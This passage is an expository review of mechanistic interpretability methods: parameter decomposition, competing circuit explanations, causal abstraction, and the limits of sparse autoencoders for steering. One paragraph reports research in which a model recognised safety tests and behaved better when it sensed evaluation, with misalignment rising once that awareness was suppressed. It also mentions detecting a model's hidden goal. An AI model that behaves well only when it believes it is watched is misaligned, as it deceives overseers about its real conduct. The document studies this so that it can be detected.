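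The network's output has to stay the same whichever combination of unimportant subcomponents is removed, which is much stricter than requiring this only when all of them are removed at once. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a token's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one does not, so VPD has to count both as important. Since nobody can test every combination, SPD tested random ones. VPD adds an adversary, which searches for the combination that changes the output most.

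The strict test also discourages feature splitting. Suppose VPD split a mechanism into ten full-strength copies, one for each context, and marked only one as important at a time. The copies would add up to ten times the original weights, and switching on the unimportant ones would make the output far too large.

Bushnaq and colleagues allowed VPD up to 38,912 subcomponents, but it used only about 10,000, with an average of 205 important for each token. When they trained versions with half, twice and four times that limit, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a slightly different count. In their transcoders, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. SAEs failed this kind of test, so the VPD result is one of the better pieces of evidence that a network has a definite set of parts. However, two decompositions of the same size could still contain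 different subcomponents, so a stable number doesn't prove that the set is stable.

The decomposition is only approximate. The original model had a loss of 2.71, and all the subcomponents together had a loss of 2.72. With only the important ones switched on for each token, the loss rose to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training. The decomposition also failed the strict test when the adversary had more steps to search for a damaging combination. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps but 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks would not necessarily be desirable, but the model evidently depends on some combinations of the subcomponents that VPD labels unimportant.

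In the main comparison with transcoders, VPD reproduced the model's predictions better for a given number of active parts. This was partly because the researchers had trained VPD on the final output and the transcoders on each layer separately. When both methods were trained on the same objective, VPD no longer had a consistent lead, although it did better when the test differed from the training objective. The researchers also asked a language model to spot the odd one out among texts that activate a given part. Once they ignored very small importances, VPD's subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder latents, and better than latents from transcoders trained end to end. End-to-end training takes more of the network's computation into account, but here it made the latents less coherent.

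VPD's clearest advantage is with attention layers, which transcoders and SAEs have not handled well. In the model's second attention layer, several heads share the work of attending to the previous token, so labeling the one that mostly does this a "previous token head" and treating it as a unit leaves out the others' contribution. VPD found one subcomponent in the query weights and another in the key weights, each spanning several heads, that together raise attention to recent tokens but not to distant ones. When the researchers removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply, while removing others had little effect. This pair of subcomponents is therefore a better unit here than the single head.

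*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* reports an early attempt to edit a model using such parts. The researchers adjusted the strength of a single subcomponent related to German, which made the model about as bad at German as random guessing, with little damage to its English. The adjustment required only about four tokens of German text, but they acknowledge that this is "cheating" in a sense, since they had already used German text to find and label the subcomponent.

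In a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers call the approach "more-or-less ready" for larger models. The experiments on one small model make that worth trying, but the losses and the adversarial results suggest that a decomposition of a larger model could also leave out a lot.

### Atoms of a different kind

Parameter decomposition still requires atoms, but the atoms are mechanisms. Braun and colleagues want each component to be a basic unit of computation, not a combination of several. They suggest defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. By this definition, "car or cat" is a feature only if the network has a mechanism dedicated to it. Likewise, "elephant" in Bushnaq's example can be a feature even though an elephant breaks down into attributes, as long as the circuit that looks up elephants does not break down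 into simpler circuits.

This is an improvement in one respect, because the answer depends on what the network does with a variable and not just on statistics of its activations. But the old difficulties return in a new form. Suppose two unrelated mechanisms read different directions, v₁ and v₂, and write to the same direction u. Their sum is

uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ

which is also rank-one. If the two are never needed on the same token, one merged subcomponent satisfies the requirement to use few parts just as well as two separate ones. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent took part in two unrelated computations.

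The researchers added a penalty to discourage merging separate mechanisms into one subcomponent. A subcomponent that is fully important on n tokens gets a penalty of n log₂(1 + n). If two mechanisms are each needed on a different set of 100 tokens, the total penalty is 2 × 100 × log₂(101), or about 1,330, when they are separate, and 200 × log₂(201), or about 1,530, when they are merged. The researchers chose this formula because it worked well enough, and they are not confident that it is the best option. A different measure of simplicity could give different atoms. APD's measure also depends on how the network is divided into layers, so a computation spread over two layers can count as more complex than the same computation in one.

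There may also be no atomic mechanisms to find. Bushnaq and colleagues describe parts that meet all their conditions as strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, but add that this assumes such mechanisms exist outside toy models. Smith's tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle here than for a dictionary of features, because a part of the weights can carry out a rule that no activation represents. A person would still have to work out the rule from that part's effects.

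Understanding the parts one by one would not be enough either. With an average of 205 important subcomponents per token, a sentence of 20 tokens involves about 4,100 uses of them. For particular behaviours, Bushnaq and colleagues prune the subcomponents and graph how the remaining ones affect one another, much as other researchers do with latents and neurons. They could usually interpret subcomponents without grouping them into larger mechanisms. Whether the atoms are features or mechanisms, following a whole computation is harder than interpreting its parts, as it is with a computer's logic gates.

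## Whether an understandable circuit can be wrong

A person may be able to follow a circuit from input to output even though the network works differently. The circuit standard relies on tests, such as the faithfulness test, to catch these mistakes. But if incompatible explanations of the same network can pass the tests, a clear explanation that passes may still be false.

### Several circuits for one network

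Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained MLPs on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. One was XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The networks were small enough to search thoroughly, and the researchers used two strategies to look for explanations of them. The first finds a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then works out what the circuit computes. The second starts with an algorithm and looks for a place in the network that carries it out. Both produced many incompatible explanations that met the field's criteria. Some differed on which algorithm the network runs, and others on where in the network it runs.

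We can see how this happens in an invented network for XOR. It has inputs A and B and four hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(A + B)

h₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1)

h₃ = ReLU(A − B)

h₄ = ReLU(B − A)

Its output is y = ½h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, and it answers "yes" if y is above 0.25.

| A | B | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
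| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we set h₃ and h₄ to zero, the network still answers correctly for all four combinations of A and B. The remaining circuit checks that at least one of A and B is on and that they aren't both on. If we set h₁ and h₂ to zero instead, the answers are also correct, but the remaining circuit detects A without B or B without A. A person can easily follow either circuit. Of the 16 possible sets of hidden neurons, six give the right answer for every combination.

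Both explanations fail the completeness test because each leaves something out. If we remove h₁ and h₂ from the whole network, it still works, but removing them from the first circuit leaves nothing. The network runs both methods side by side. We can find this out by trying every subset because the network is so small. Wang and colleagues couldn't try every subset even for just the 26 attention heads in their circuit.

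A single circuit can also have more than one interpretation. On ordinary inputs, h₃ and h₄ are never both active, so the second circuit could be computing "h₃ or h₄" or "exactly one of h₃ and h₄". To find out which, we can run the circuit on A = 1, B = 0 and set h₄ to the value it has when A = 0 and B = 1. Both neurons are now 1, and y is 1, which matches "h₃ or h₄".

Some explanations that seem to compete are the same explanation in different words. "A or B" always has the same value as "not (not A and not B)", so two formulas that differ only in this way are equivalent descriptions of the network. Counting them separately would overstate the number of competing explanations.

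### Swapping a variable between inputs

Replacing h₄ with its value from another input is an example of a test from *causal abstraction*. In this approach, an explanation is an algorithm with named variables, each corresponding to part of the network. Researchers change a variable in the algorithm, make the matching change in the network, and check whether both give the same answer.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) apply this to sentences like the one about John and Mary. One of their examples is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned, and it answers with the other person's name.

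To test this, we could take the variable's value from a sentence in which the first person does the giving, such as "Tom and Ann found a coin. Tom gave it to", and insert it into the algorithm's run on the mango sentence. The algorithm then outputs "Kristi". The network should also output "Kristi" when we swap the matching part of its activations. If it outputs "Ann", the swap has carried over the name as well as the position. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

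The variable may not correspond to any single neuron, so researchers translate the activation h into new coordinates with a reversible function φ, called an *alignment map*. They swap some of these coordinates between two inputs, then convert the result back into an activation with φ⁻¹. The coordinates are neurons if φ leaves the activation unchanged, and directions if φ is a rotation. With a more complicated φ, researchers can find variables that lie along curves or in other arrangements. They usually train φ to make the network agree with the algorithm as often as possible, then measure the agreement on new pairs of inputs.

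### When the alignment map does the work

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires φ to be simple. Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, as long as these conditions hold:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list is infinite, as with strings of text.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
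- For every layer and every possible answer, some activation in that layer leads to that answer.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Language models come close to satisfying the second and third conditions in practice, though the third can fail in theory. Roughly, the theorem holds because an activation that is unique to its input contains all the information in that input. A sufficiently complicated φ can identify the input from the activation, compute the value of any variable in the algorithm, and store that value in its own coordinate. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can map the new values to an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm would give. The network then matches the algorithm perfectly, but φ has carried out the algorithm's computation and the network has only turned the resulting activation into an answer.

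The theorem proves that such a map exists, not that training would find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, the most complicated of which were small reversible neural networks. They did this for a small network on a puzzle about equality, and for Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the sentences about names. Only the Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters had learned to complete sentences like the one about the mango. Yet with a complicated map, the algorithm perfectly matched randomly initialised models of every size. These models had learned nothing, so the match can't have revealed how they solve the task.

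The puzzle is to decide whether (x₁ = x₂) has the same truth value as (x₃ = x₄). Using rotations as maps, Sutter and colleagues found that two algorithms for the puzzle matched a trained three-layer network much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones. A researcher who tried only rotations might conclude that the network has finished using the algorithms' variables by the third layer, but the difference between layers disappeared with a complicated map. The same kind of map reached over 80 percent accuracy on an untrained network. A third algorithm, which copies x₁ before computing the answer, stayed near 50 percent with every map, probably because even the most complicated one wasn't powerful enough.

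Limiting φ to linear functions blocks the theorem, but it assumes that the network stores the variables as directions, as the linear representation hypothesis claims. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once training was complete, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's progress on the task. Some variables may not be stored linearly, though. This creates the dilemma in the paper's title, because linear maps would miss those variables, but once researchers allow more complicated maps, they have no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much.

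The result is less damaging to circuits made of attention heads or neurons, because researchers who ablate a head don't train a map to find it. It applies most directly when researchers start with an algorithm and search the network for a match.

### Dormant pathways

A linear map can mislead too. Méloux and colleagues discuss a warning by Makelov and colleagues that a swap may activate a *dormant pathway*, a route through the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs. For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, but later layers ignore it. They read the second, which is always zero on ordinary inputs.

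Now we swap the component along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2. The plural sentence has the activation (1, 0) and the singular one has (−1, 0), so their components along the diagonal are 1/√2 and −1/√2. Giving the plural sentence the singular component subtracts (1, 1):

(1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1)

The second coordinate is now −1, and later layers respond to it. The network behaves as if it stored the subject's number along the diagonal and used it, although it does neither on ordinary inputs.

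Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who only wants to control the network could use the diagonal successfully, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how the network normally chooses a verb. Méloux and colleagues think that stating the goal resolves much of the disagreement. They describe a pragmatic view on which researchers judge explanations by how useful they are, not how close they are to the truth, so several can be acceptable at once. This view is reasonable for steering a model, but it offers little to anyone who needs to know what the model will do when nobody intervenes.

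### Three accounts of modular addition

Researchers have revised their explanation of how small networks do modular addition, even though these are among the best understood networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after division by 59. The networks represent a number *a* as a point on a circle, (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* is a multiple of 2π/59. Each network uses a handful of values of *w*.

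In the first account, from 2023, Nanda and colleagues proposed that the MLP layer multiplies sines and cosines, which gives the position of the sum:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

The network can then score each possible answer c by cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct. The researchers had checked this on every possible input but had not explained how the layer does it. The later guess that the layer takes a difference of two squares provided that explanation.

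The third account concerns a close relative of the first network, in which attention always gives both numbers equal weight. The network averages the two points, which gives the midpoint between them. If s = w(a + b)/2 and m = cos(w(a − b)/2), the midpoint is

(m cos s, m sin s)

The MLP then has to double the angle s, since 2s = w(a + b). Yip and colleagues found that its neurons approximate an integral:

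∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a + b − c)

where φ runs from −π to π. Each neuron has its own value of φ and contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. This predicts that the angle in a neuron's output weights should be twice the angle in its input weights. In the network they examined most closely, the angles fitted this line almost perfectly, and the findings held in another 150 networks.

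We can also test the idea about squares on these networks. Squaring the coordinates of the midpoint would give m² cos 2s, so a midpoint half as far from the centre would produce a quarter of the output. Under the integral, it would produce half, because multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. The formula that fitted the trained networks contains the size of m rather than its square, which favours the integral. This doesn't strictly refute the first account, which was about a network with ordinary attention.

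### Did the earlier accounts count as understanding?

Yip and colleagues say that checking every input provides "zero understanding" of how the MLP works inside. They measure understanding by how much computation it takes to verify what the layer does. There are 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs of numbers, so running a layer with P weights on every pair takes about 3,481 × P steps. The integral lets them bound the layer's error in roughly P + 3,481 steps. They count any bound on the relative error below 100 percent as meaningful, so such a bound shows that the explanation captures something real, but not that it is exact.

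Their verdict is too harsh if we want to understand the network as a whole. Someone who knows that the MLP combines two positions on a circle can follow the rest of the calculation and predict the answers. The account has one gap, which is clearly marked. The guess about squares explained more but had less support. An explanation with a gap can therefore be safer than one that fills the gap with a plausible mechanism.

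Researchers can't check a language model on every input, so they have to rely on an explanation of how a step works to predict what it will do on inputs they haven't tried.

### Descriptions at different levels

One reply to the problem of rival explanations is that many of them are compatible because they describe a network at different levels. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of description: what a system computes, which algorithm it uses, and how the hardware carries it out. "It adds numbers and keeps the remainder", "it doubles an angle" and "these neurons approximate an integral" can all be true of the same network. But "it multiplies by squaring" and "it approximates an integral" do compete, because both describe how the same layer does the same job.

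Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that there is a fact of the matter about whether such explanations are correct. They hold that a trained network contains an *ur-explanation*, an idealised account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. An explanation is *explanatorily faithful* if its intermediate values closely match the network's activations at each layer. This is stricter than requiring the same outputs. In the XOR network, a circuit with only h₁ and h₂ gives the right answers but leaves out half of what the hidden layer does.

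They also argue that the ur-explanation is unique, which seems to conflict with the results on Boolean functions. Both positions can hold if many explanations pass current tests but only one matches the network fully. However, researchers need a way to translate between an explanation's variables and the network's activations to compare them. The theorem about alignment maps shows that a translation with enough freedom can make almost anything match. Explanatory faithfulness therefore needs a limit on the translation, as causal abstraction does.

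Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on its purpose and on how much precision a person needs. They also propose a conjecture, the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a system that has learned general explanations of the world. Its weak form is that people can understand most of what is important. They offer no argument for either form, but they think interpretability can't succeed if even the weak one is false.

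Even if the conjecture is true and a readable, correct explanation exists, the readable explanation researchers have found could be a different, incorrect one. If the conjecture is false, insisting on readability is riskier, because researchers who discard whatever they can't follow may keep only false explanations.

### Predictions that separate rivals

A second reply is that rival explanations usually disagree about something researchers can test. In the first account of modular addition, the score for the right answer doesn't depend on the difference between a and b, but in the third it shrinks as m shrinks. When w = 2π/59 and a and b differ by 29, their points are almost opposite each other on the circle, so the midpoint is near the centre and m is about 0.03. If the third account is right, the network should have trouble with such pairs.

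The trained networks' scores nevertheless looked more like those of the first account. Yip and colleagues explain this by showing that the networks also use frequencies twice as high. For the same pair of numbers, doubling w raises the size of m to more than 0.99, which makes up for the weak signal. Someone who compared only the final scores could have chosen the wrong algorithm.

Testing on new inputs also exposes some of the false matches that complicated maps produce. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with different names. The map had learned about particular names instead of a general variable. The bracket-counting circuit passed a harder test of this kind by predicting mistakes on unusual lists.

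This reply has limits. Some of the maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, so researchers have to choose inputs that differ in the right way. XOR has only four inputs, so there are no new ones to try, and only interventions can distinguish between rival explanations. If two explanations agree on every input and every intervention that matters to us, we have no practical reason to choose between them.

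### Whether atomic features would help

Knowing a network's atomic features would remove one source of error. Researchers would already know which variables to swap, so they could not adjust an alignment map until their preferred algorithm fitted. They would also notice if an explanation relied on a direction that ordinary inputs never activate.

Before researchers could use atomic features to check whether a circuit is right, they would have to show that they had found the right features, using the same kinds of intervention that can mislead them about circuits. Sparse autoencoders can't settle which features are right, because training them with different random seeds produces different latents.

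Someone who knew the correct atomic features could still be wrong about how the network combines them. A and B are as simple as variables can be, but the XOR network still has two plausible circuits that use them. In modular addition, researchers could read the sines and cosines entering and leaving the MLP years before anyone explained how the MLP computed its outputs from its inputs.

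## What each standard asks of researchers

Neither standard prevents mistakes, so both include tests. But researchers looking for atomic features will run different experiments and stop at different points than researchers looking for a circuit people can follow.

| | Atomic-feature standard | Circuit standard |
|---|---|---|
| What to search for | Every variable the network uses that doesn't divide into simpler ones it also uses | A set of variables, simple or composite, that together carry out a behaviour |
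| What training rewards | Rebuilding activations or weights from few parts | Keeping the network's answers on a task with few parts or connections |
| What counts as success | No part divides further, a larger dictionary adds nothing, and a new seed gives the same parts | The circuit is faithful, complete and minimal, and a person can use it to predict what the network will do |
| When to stop | When interventions reveal no further division that the network uses | When the circuit passes its tests on every kind of input it should cover |
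| What failure looks like | Latents that divide, go missing or change with the seed | A clear account that fails under intervention, or a faithful circuit that nobody can follow |

Under both standards, the usual training objective omits the most important property. Training for sparsity favours composite features, so researchers looking for atomic ones have to change the objective or test each latent afterwards. Researchers who prune a network to find a circuit usually judge it by how few parts it has, so a circuit with ten parts that nobody can label scores better than one with twelve parts that are easy to label.

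The standards differ more basically in when researchers can stop testing. One experiment can show that a latent is composite, by changing one part without the other and getting a different effect. To show that a latent is atomic, researchers would have to rule out every possible division, so in practice they stop when they run out of divisions to try. Testing a circuit has a clearer stopping point, but only for a chosen range of inputs. To cover a new kind of sentence later, researchers have to start testing again.

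### One classifier under both standards

Suppose a company trains a classifier on a language model's activations to mark customers' messages as urgent or routine. Most urgent messages in the training data came from businesses, which write formally. The company wants to know why the classifier now marks formal thank-you letters as urgent.

Let u be 1 for an urgent message and f be 1 for a formal one, and let both be 0 otherwise. The classifier computes

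score = 3u + 2f

and marks a message as urgent if the score is above 1.5. A formal thank-you letter scores 2.

To find a circuit, we train an SAE on the classifier's input activations. The SAE has three relevant latents, which respond to formal urgent messages, formal routine messages and informal urgent messages. They add 5, 2 and 3 to the score, respectively. All three are composite, but they still explain the mistake. The thank-you letter activated the latent for formal routine messages, which added 2 to its score.

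We can call this result understood only after the circuit passes four tests. First, we run the classifier on these three latents alone and check that its answers stay the same. Second, we remove all three from the full activations. If the classifier can still tell some messages apart, it is using something else, such as their length. Third, we remove each latent separately to check that it is needed. Finally, we rewrite a few hundred messages in a different style and use the circuit to predict the new answers. If the circuit is right, the classifier will label a routine informal message "urgent" when we make it formal, and will label an urgent message "urgent" in either style.

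Under the atomic-feature standard, we would still have to notice that 5 = 3 + 2, look for separate directions for urgency and formality, and change each one alone to confirm that the model uses them separately. Formality might then split into long words, complete sentences and polite greetings, and urgency into danger and deadlines. To understand the whole model, we would also need every feature unrelated to this classifier. Most of this work would not change our answer to the company.

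Some of it would help with a repair, though. If we delete both latents that involve formality, formal urgent messages score 0 and the classifier marks them as routine. If we delete only the latent for formal routine messages, every answer is correct, but formal urgent messages still score 5 while informal urgent ones score 3. If staff deal with the highest scores first, they will still answer businesses first. With separate variables, we can set the weight on f to zero, and every urgent message scores 3. We could get the same result with the composites by also reducing the 5 to a 3, but we would have to compare messages that differ only in style to find the right number.

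A composite can also mix irrelevant properties with relevant ones, such as formal writing with legal deadlines. For this project, a sensible rule is to keep dividing a variable until each part is entirely relevant or entirely irrelevant to the task. Long words and polite greetings are both irrelevant, so we don't need to separate them. Researchers made the same kind of judgement about each latent when they used SHIFT to remove gender from a classifier of professions.

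### Whether clearer features are more useful

Such a repair relies on latents with clear meanings having predictable effects on the model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility*, tested how closely the two go together. They trained 90 SAEs of five types on three language models and gave each SAE two scores. For interpretability, a language model described a sample of latents and used the descriptions to predict which new texts would activate them. For usefulness, the researchers *steered* the models, which means that they added a latent's direction to the residual stream to bring its concept into the model's answers. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (C), followed the user's instruction (I) and was fluent (F):

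steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any rating is zero, the score is zero, so a model can't do well by repeating the word "cake" in response to every question.

The rank correlation between interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65 percent of pairs, ignoring ties, compared with 50 percent by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active latents, but there was no clear relationship among those with 520 or 820.

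Some latents hardly affect the output even when their meaning is clear, so the researchers selected the latents that changed the model's next-token probabilities the most when amplified. This improved steering by about 53 percent over the best earlier selection method, and the correlation between interpretability and steering disappeared. One likely reason is that the descriptions come from texts that activate a latent, while steering depends on what later layers do with its direction. Neither score measures atomicity, since a latent for blue squares could score high on both.

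Steering can also change more than the intended concept. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with four known properties: tense, sentiment, subject area and whether the verb was active or passive. By standard statistical measures, the SAEs separated these properties well. Most latents tracked only one property, though a probe needed at least ten latents to get most of the available information about it. The researchers then strengthened one latent at a time and measured the changes with probes on the model's last layer:

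selectivity = intended change / sum of the changes in other properties

An ordinary SAE on Pythia-70M had an average selectivity of 0.30, so the side effects typically added up to about three times the intended effect. Each one could still be small, because the sum covers all the values of the other three properties. A few latents were much more selective.

When the researchers strengthened two latents together, the latents' effects almost exactly added up. Suppose one latent raises positive sentiment by 2 and past tense by 1, and another raises them by 0.5 and 2. Together they would raise sentiment by about 2.5 and past tense by about 3. We can predict the combined effect, even though neither latent controls a single property. So finding separate directions doesn't guarantee that we can change one property without changing others. True atomic features might do better than these latents.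 The sentences also came from a simple grammar, so the side effects could be different in ordinary text.

Mueller and colleagues also varied how often two properties occurred together in the training data. Above a correlation of 0.5, most methods became worse at telling the properties apart, including probes trained on labelled examples. This is a problem for the company's classifier because formal messages in its data are usually urgent. We should look for the formality direction in a different set of messages, where formality and urgency vary independently.

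### Building a dictionary by hand

If researchers know which variables a circuit uses, they don't need an SAE to find them. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a *supervised dictionary* for the circuit that completes the sentence about John and Mary. They described each sentence by the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. They calculated a vector for each possible value, such as

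v(Mary) = average activation when the answer is "Mary" − average activation over all sentences

An activation is then approximately the overall average plus three vectors, one for each attribute. To change the answer from "Mary" to "Ann" inside the network, the researchers subtracted v(Mary) and added v(Ann). They checked these edits against the activations from real sentences about Ann. The dictionary contained the information the model needed for the task, and it let them change one attribute without changing the others.

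They then tried to make the same edits with SAEs by removing one latent and adding another. SAEs with the usual sparsity penalty did much worse than the supervised dictionary. Two newer types of SAE, trained only on sentences for this task, came close to it, especially when the researchers chose the latents that worked best for each edit, regardless of their meanings.

A dictionary can allow an accurate edit without separating the attributes. Makelov and colleagues describe an imaginary SAE with about 100,000 latents, one for every combination of the three attributes. It could change "Mary" to "Ann" by swapping a single latent, but the swap would replace everything the dictionary represents about the sentence, including the repeated name and the order. So they also measured how much of the activation each edit removed.

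The supervised dictionary fits the circuit standard well. It gives researchers variables they can name and change, and they don't have to know whether "the answer is Mary" can be broken down further. But they have to identify the right attributes in advance, which takes a lot of work for each task, and the method is easiest to apply to sentences built from a template.

Researchers who don't know the attributes still have to choose an SAE's dictionary size. Leask and colleagues advise them to try several sizes and use whichever suits the task, though they acknowledge that their methods don't identify the right size. For the company's classifier, a small dictionary with one latent for formal writing might make the repair easier. A large dictionary that divides formal messages by subject might explain a single mistake more precisely.

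### What each purpose requires

The circuit standard is enough to explain one output. For example, we can say that the latent for formal routine messages made the classifier mark a thank-you letter as urgent, and check this by setting that latent to zero.

Predicting behaviour on new inputs requires a circuit that passes its tests on a wide range of inputs, including unusual ones. Composite variables are riskier for this purpose because they may not cover combinations missing from the training data, such as informal urgent messages. Separate variables for urgency and formality would cover that combination, even if neither variable is atomic.

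To detect a dangerous property, we need a detector that responds to every case. Neither standard guarantees this, and because of absorption, even a latent with a clear meaning can miss cases. If we have labelled examples, a probe is usually the better choice. Mueller and colleagues found that probes identified known concepts much more accurately than SAEs did. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports that it had expected probes that read a few SAE latents to work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but for the most part they did not. The team still finds SAEs useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal.

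To edit a model, we need a circuit and a separate test for side effects. Atomic features would help when a composite feature mixes something we want to remove with something we want to keep. But the steering experiments give us reason to test each edit directly, even an edit to a feature that seems simple.

Neither standard is enough to show that nothing harmful was missed. A circuit for each known task leaves out behaviours that nobody has tested. A complete list of atomic features comes closer, but it could still miss harmful combinations of features, or behaviour directed at a goal that the network doesn't represent. No current method comes close to guaranteeing that nothing harmful was missed in a large model.

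### Partial understanding or full reverse engineering

How much of a network to explain is a separate question from which variables to use. Google DeepMind's team used to aim to reverse engineer networks completely, but now recommends starting with a practical safety problem and trying the simplest methods first. It measures progress with *proxy tasks*, tests on current models that stand in for problems researchers expect with future ones.

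The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, but it had become much better at recognising that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness, the rate rose to about 8 percent. They had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it. This is even less demanding than the circuit standard, since the researchers did not need to know how the model recognised a test.

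Google DeepMind's team gives several reasons to doubt that full reverse engineering is close. SAEs still have large reconstruction errors, networks compensate when researchers ablate a part, and models increasingly work through long conversations and use outside tools. The team doesn't rule out full reverse engineering and calls it "one bet among several". *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on the pragmatic approach. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* worried that this approach would discourage important discoveries, because scientists such as Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how people would use their work.

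Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models, defended the goal of fully understanding networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also in December 2025. He argues that if we don't know why a safety method works, we can't tell when it will stop working, and that future models may be very different from current ones. He admits that every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests researchers can think of, so he proposes starting with weaker tests and making them stricter over time. One idea is to replace a feature's activations with values predicted from its written explanation and check whether the model performs as well as before. A composite feature could pass this test, so Gao can aim to explain the whole network without accepting the atomic-feature standard.

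One commenter replied that a person can't hold in mind all the detail a model has learned about the world. Even to answer one question with certainty, someone would have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model changes the answer. This objection is strong against guarantees but weaker against Gao's practical argument, because an engineer can find a fault with a debugger without understanding the entire program.

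AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) is more sceptical. It compares large models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following individual molecules. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, and any explanation short enough for a person to understand would leave out the unusual cases where many of the dangers lie. As an example of the field's poor record, the article cites a circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that took researchers months to find and worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. The article recommends studying and controlling patterns of activity across many neurons instead.

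If this view is right, researchers cannot meet either standard for a whole large model. The argument about size is weaker for a single behaviour, which may use only a small part of the network. Explanations also sometimes cover unusual cases. Researchers used the bracket-counting circuit to predict mistakes on unusual lists, although that model was small. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* also disputes the claim that the field has a poor record, and lists improvements in image classifiers and language models that came from interpretability. Most of these needed only partial understanding, so they support the pragmatic approach more than the ambitious one.

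The ambitious approach still has support. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, the executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a plan to search for explanations automatically, using the same kind of optimisation that trains networks. A good explanation would let researchers estimate, for example, how often a model solves a certain type of maths problem without running the model on any such problems. The director thinks it very likely that such explanations exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is not much harder than training the network. The post gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems can replace its researchers. The main test of these explanations would be whether they predict accurately, so they might not need to consist of atomic features or be simple enough for a person to follow.
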